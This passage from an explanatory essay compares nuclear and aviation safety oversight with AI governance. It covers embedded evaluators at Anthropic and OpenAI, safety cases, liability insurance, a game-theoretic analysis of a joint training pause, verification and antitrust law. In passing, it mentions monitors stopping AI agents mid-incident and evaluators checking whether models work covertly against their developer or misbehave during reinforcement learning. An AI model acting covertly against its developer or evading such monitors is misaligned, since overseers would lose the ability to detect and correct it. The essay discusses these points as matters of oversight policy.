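Owners can also insure against the cost of replacement power after an accident. In the 1980s the industry's own insurer paid nothing for the first 26 weeks of an outage and then paid for up to two years. This cover reduces the owner's costs from a serious fault, but not from a 20-day check.

If insurance covered the full daily margin after 26 weeks, the owner in the earlier example would lose about $346m from a serious fault instead of $784m. It would then do a $16m check immediately only if waiting raised the chance of the fault by more than 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points without insurance. If the insurer paid from the first day, the threshold would be 8 points. The 26-week wait therefore preserves much of the owner's financial incentive to avoid an outage.

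The same policy could make an owner more willing to report a fault it has found. If the repair would stop the plant for a year, an uninsured owner would lose $292m in margin by reporting the fault, while an insured one would lose about $146m if the policy covered the repair. Insurers can reduce the harm to safety by charging risky plants more or refusing claims that result from neglect. FirstEnergy went to arbitration with its insurer over Davis-Besse, so owners cannot be sure that an insurer will pay.

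State utility commissions can also reduce or increase a plant owner's fear of an outage. After the Three Mile Island accident, the owner had to borrow to buy replacement power, and the commissions in Pennsylvania and New Jersey took over a year to let it raise prices to cover the cost. They also stopped it from earning a return on the site's undamaged reactor until that reactor restarted in 1985.

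### Review by other owners

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American utilities' own review body, inspects each plant about every two years with teams that include staff from other plants. It grades the plant and tells the owner's chief executive what needs to improve. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with others, so a bad grade embarrasses the people who set budgets. The industry's insurer has used the grades in setting premiums.

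A short essay by aashishreddy suggests that INPO emerged partly because one owner's negligence could trigger assessments on all the others. But the assessment was then only $5m per reactor. Owners probably had more to fear from the industry-wide refits and long shutdowns that another accident could bring.

INPO had criticised Peach Bottom before the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, but the owner did not fix the problems in time. In early 1988 INPO sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO could embarrass managers but had no power to close their plant. It keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly to reviewers but prevents outsiders from judging how well the reviews work.

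### Protecting people who report

American law forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also fine the company.

Protection makes people more likely to reveal a hidden fault. In the earlier example of a fault known to 20 people, if protection raises each person's chance of telling an outsider from 2% to 5%, the chance that at least one of them tells rises from about 33% to 64%. The penalty needed to deter concealment then falls from about $32m to $9m.

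The protection is often weaker in practice. In 1993 the NRC fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 for harassing an engineer who had raised concerns at Millstone. The fine was about equal to the margin one reactor earns in three hours in the earlier example. In 1996, after more complaints, the NRC ordered the company to let outsiders oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. In Japan, the regulator gave TEPCO the name of the man who had reported its falsified records. At Chubu, complaints made inside the company achieved nothing. Workers therefore need someone independent to report to, as well as protection against dismissal.

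### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

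NASA removes names from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before it shares them. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA has used them to issue thousands of safety alerts.

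The reports are voluntary, so they cannot be used to measure how often a mistake happens. They also disrupt the airline little, because reporting a misheard instruction does not keep the aircraft on the ground. A confidential system would therefore help most where people mainly fear blame, as the manager at Kori apparently did, and less with a reactor crack that needs three weeks of repairs. At an AI developer, it could collect reports of incidents in which a monitor stopped an agent in time, because the developer could usually continue training while others learned from them.

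### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervision, where government examiners sometimes work inside the bank, but the NRC's resident inspectors are an equally close precedent. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

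Embedded evaluators can reduce the delay from testing and make concealment harder. But they get only the access that the developer agrees to, whereas an NRC inspector has access by law. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

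Anthropic then agreed to more generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Within the next three weeks, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

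OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms are much narrower than Altman's promise.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Continuing | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the risk report | — | Needs approval |
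| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against the developer | Four months | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | — | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
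| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

*A dash marks a term not given here.*

None of OpenAI's four evaluators has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules, thezvi notes. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator who examines one training run makes concealment harder in that run but may learn nothing about the others. Even so, OpenAI accepted more outside scrutiny than any law required and plans to give Transluce broader access in 2027.

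Employees may be afraid to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. California's law on frontier models protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not clearly protect employees who talk to a private evaluator.

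### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1bn over five years, but Tom's Guide describes the $1bn as the minimum that each company expects to invest in AI safety.

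METR does not take payment from AI companies and has recently raised funding commitments of about $71m. But The American Conservative notes that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a contract with Anthropic would be, because METR would not lose a customer by criticising the company.

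In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and sometimes had other inspectors check their work. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of payment alone.

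### Safety cases, audits and the White House accord

A safety case requires the operator to prove that its system is safe, whereas at Davis-Besse some NRC officials thought they had to prove that the plant was unsafe. If an AI developer cannot continue training without an approved safety case, skipping safety tests no longer saves time.

The developer may still write a weak safety case. An RAF Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A British inquiry found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the design flaws that caused the fire.

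OpenAI says its outside assessments will complement its own safety cases, and it will show Transluce some of the documents. But OpenAI still decides whether a case is good enough. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which a model that reaches a certain capability could not advance or be sold without evidence of particular safety properties. No American law requires such evidence before training continues.

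Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Anthropic supported the bill, SB 315, The Decoder reports, and has since called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that can block dangerous models. An audit can reveal that a developer skipped a promised test, but it cannot prevent a release that has already happened.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies sooner but has no legal force. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The accord may have encouraged some outside scrutiny,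 but Altman had already promised more scrutiny two weeks earlier. A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty, though it risks damage to its reputation and perhaps pressure from the government.

### Liability and compulsory insurance for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system for AI modelled on nuclear liability. A developer would pay for a catastrophe even if victims could not prove negligence (strict liability). Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to sue its suppliers or customers (exclusive liability). The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance.

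Suppose an accident would cost the developer $784m and outsiders $5bn, as in the earlier reactor example. With no liability to outsiders, the developer would postpone a $16m check if waiting added less than 2.0 percentage points to the risk. If it were liable for up to $2bn of their losses, that threshold would fall to 0.57 points, much closer to the 0.28 points that would apply if it counted all the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the nuclear law's cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

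Compulsory insurance ensures that victims receive money even if the developer goes bankrupt. Trout hopes insurance would also correct for over-optimism. When several developers estimate a danger, the one that underestimates it most is likely to go ahead first, and an insurer could charge that developer for the risk it overlooked. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules.

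All of this depends on whether insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. As aashishreddy points out, AI systems change quickly and have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Even for reactors, Dubin and Rothwell calculated that private premiums implied a chance of a serious accident at least 30 times the NRC's estimate, unless the insurance was extremely expensive to administer. If insurers charge every developer the same because they cannot measure the danger, compulsory insurance will compensate victims but give developers little reason to take more care.

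### Why a joint slowdown costs each developer less

Rules for individual developers still leave a company that stops at a disadvantage, because its competitors keep working. In July 2026, employees of AI companies, including OpenAI researchers, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that it called for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios described the developers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing even though all would be better off if they slowed down together.

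In an invented example, developers A and B are each considering a two-week pause that would delay $250m of revenue. If only one pauses, it also loses $500m of sales to the other. Each pause is worth $200m to each company because it makes a serious incident less likely, and an incident at either would drive customers away from both and bring stricter rules.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
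| A pauses | A gains $150m; B gains $150m | A loses $550m; B gains $700m |
| A continues | A gains $700m; B loses $550m | No change for either |

A and B are each $550m better off if they continue, whatever the other does. So both continue, although each would gain $150m if both paused. If each pause were worth more than $750m to each company, either would pause alone. If it were worth less than $125m, even a joint pause would leave both worse off. Between those figures, both would benefit from an agreement to pause, but each would be tempted to break it. The public might benefit from a pause even when the companies would not.

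Some developers may be more willing to cooperate than the example assumes. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If that is true of Anthropic and its competitors, verification may be enough. If they would still rather cheat, the agreement also needs a penalty, which in the example would have to exceed $550m if cheating were certain to be discovered.

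### Verifying a pause

Detecting cheating quickly can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter it. If B could see within a day that A was still training, B could resume immediately, and A would gain only about $50m by cheating (one-fourteenth of $700m), less than the $150m it would gain by keeping the agreement.

An outsider who watches a data centre's power consumption cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Someone has to examine the developer's records and talk to its staff, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. OpenAI's four agreements would be of limited use here because none lets an evaluator see all the company's training. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

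An agreement to delay only public releases would be easier to check. Elon Musk suggested something like this when he said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Such an agreement would not address Amodei's concern about models that developers use internally to build their successors.

### Competition law

American law makes agreements like this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually find an agreement to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could count as such an agreement.

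The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that developers will stop. A binding agreement carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

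Safety may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. AI developers might persuade a court that their case was different, but they would risk years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei has asked for limited exemptions from competition law for cooperation on safety.

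Critics worry about what large developers would do with such an exemption. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel and burden newcomers with rules that only rich companies could afford. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's newer proposal would apply only to frontier companies and let regulators block training, internal use or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. This partly answers both objections, but exempting small companies does not protect one that is about to reach the frontier.

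### Companies and countries outside an agreement

A joint pause is worth less if other companies don't pause. In the example, A and B each gain $150m by pausing together. If a third company used the pause to take more than $150m of sales from each of them, both would be better off without the agreement.

Meta could be that third company. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a model without an agreement. But if Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, it also had a commercial reason to oppose a joint slowdown, which could make it harder to catch up.

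Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is the same argument a developer makes when it refuses to pause alone, with China as the competitor. China's state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions could also make an American slowdown less risky by keeping Chinese developers further behind.

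Amodei's first step is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses new models in research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models led to dangerously capable AI, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic would lose more of its lead with a longer wait unless competitors adopted it too, which is why Amodei wants a law to impose one on all frontier developers.

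The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel may help one government warn the other about a runaway system, but the agreement does not require any developer in either country to stop.
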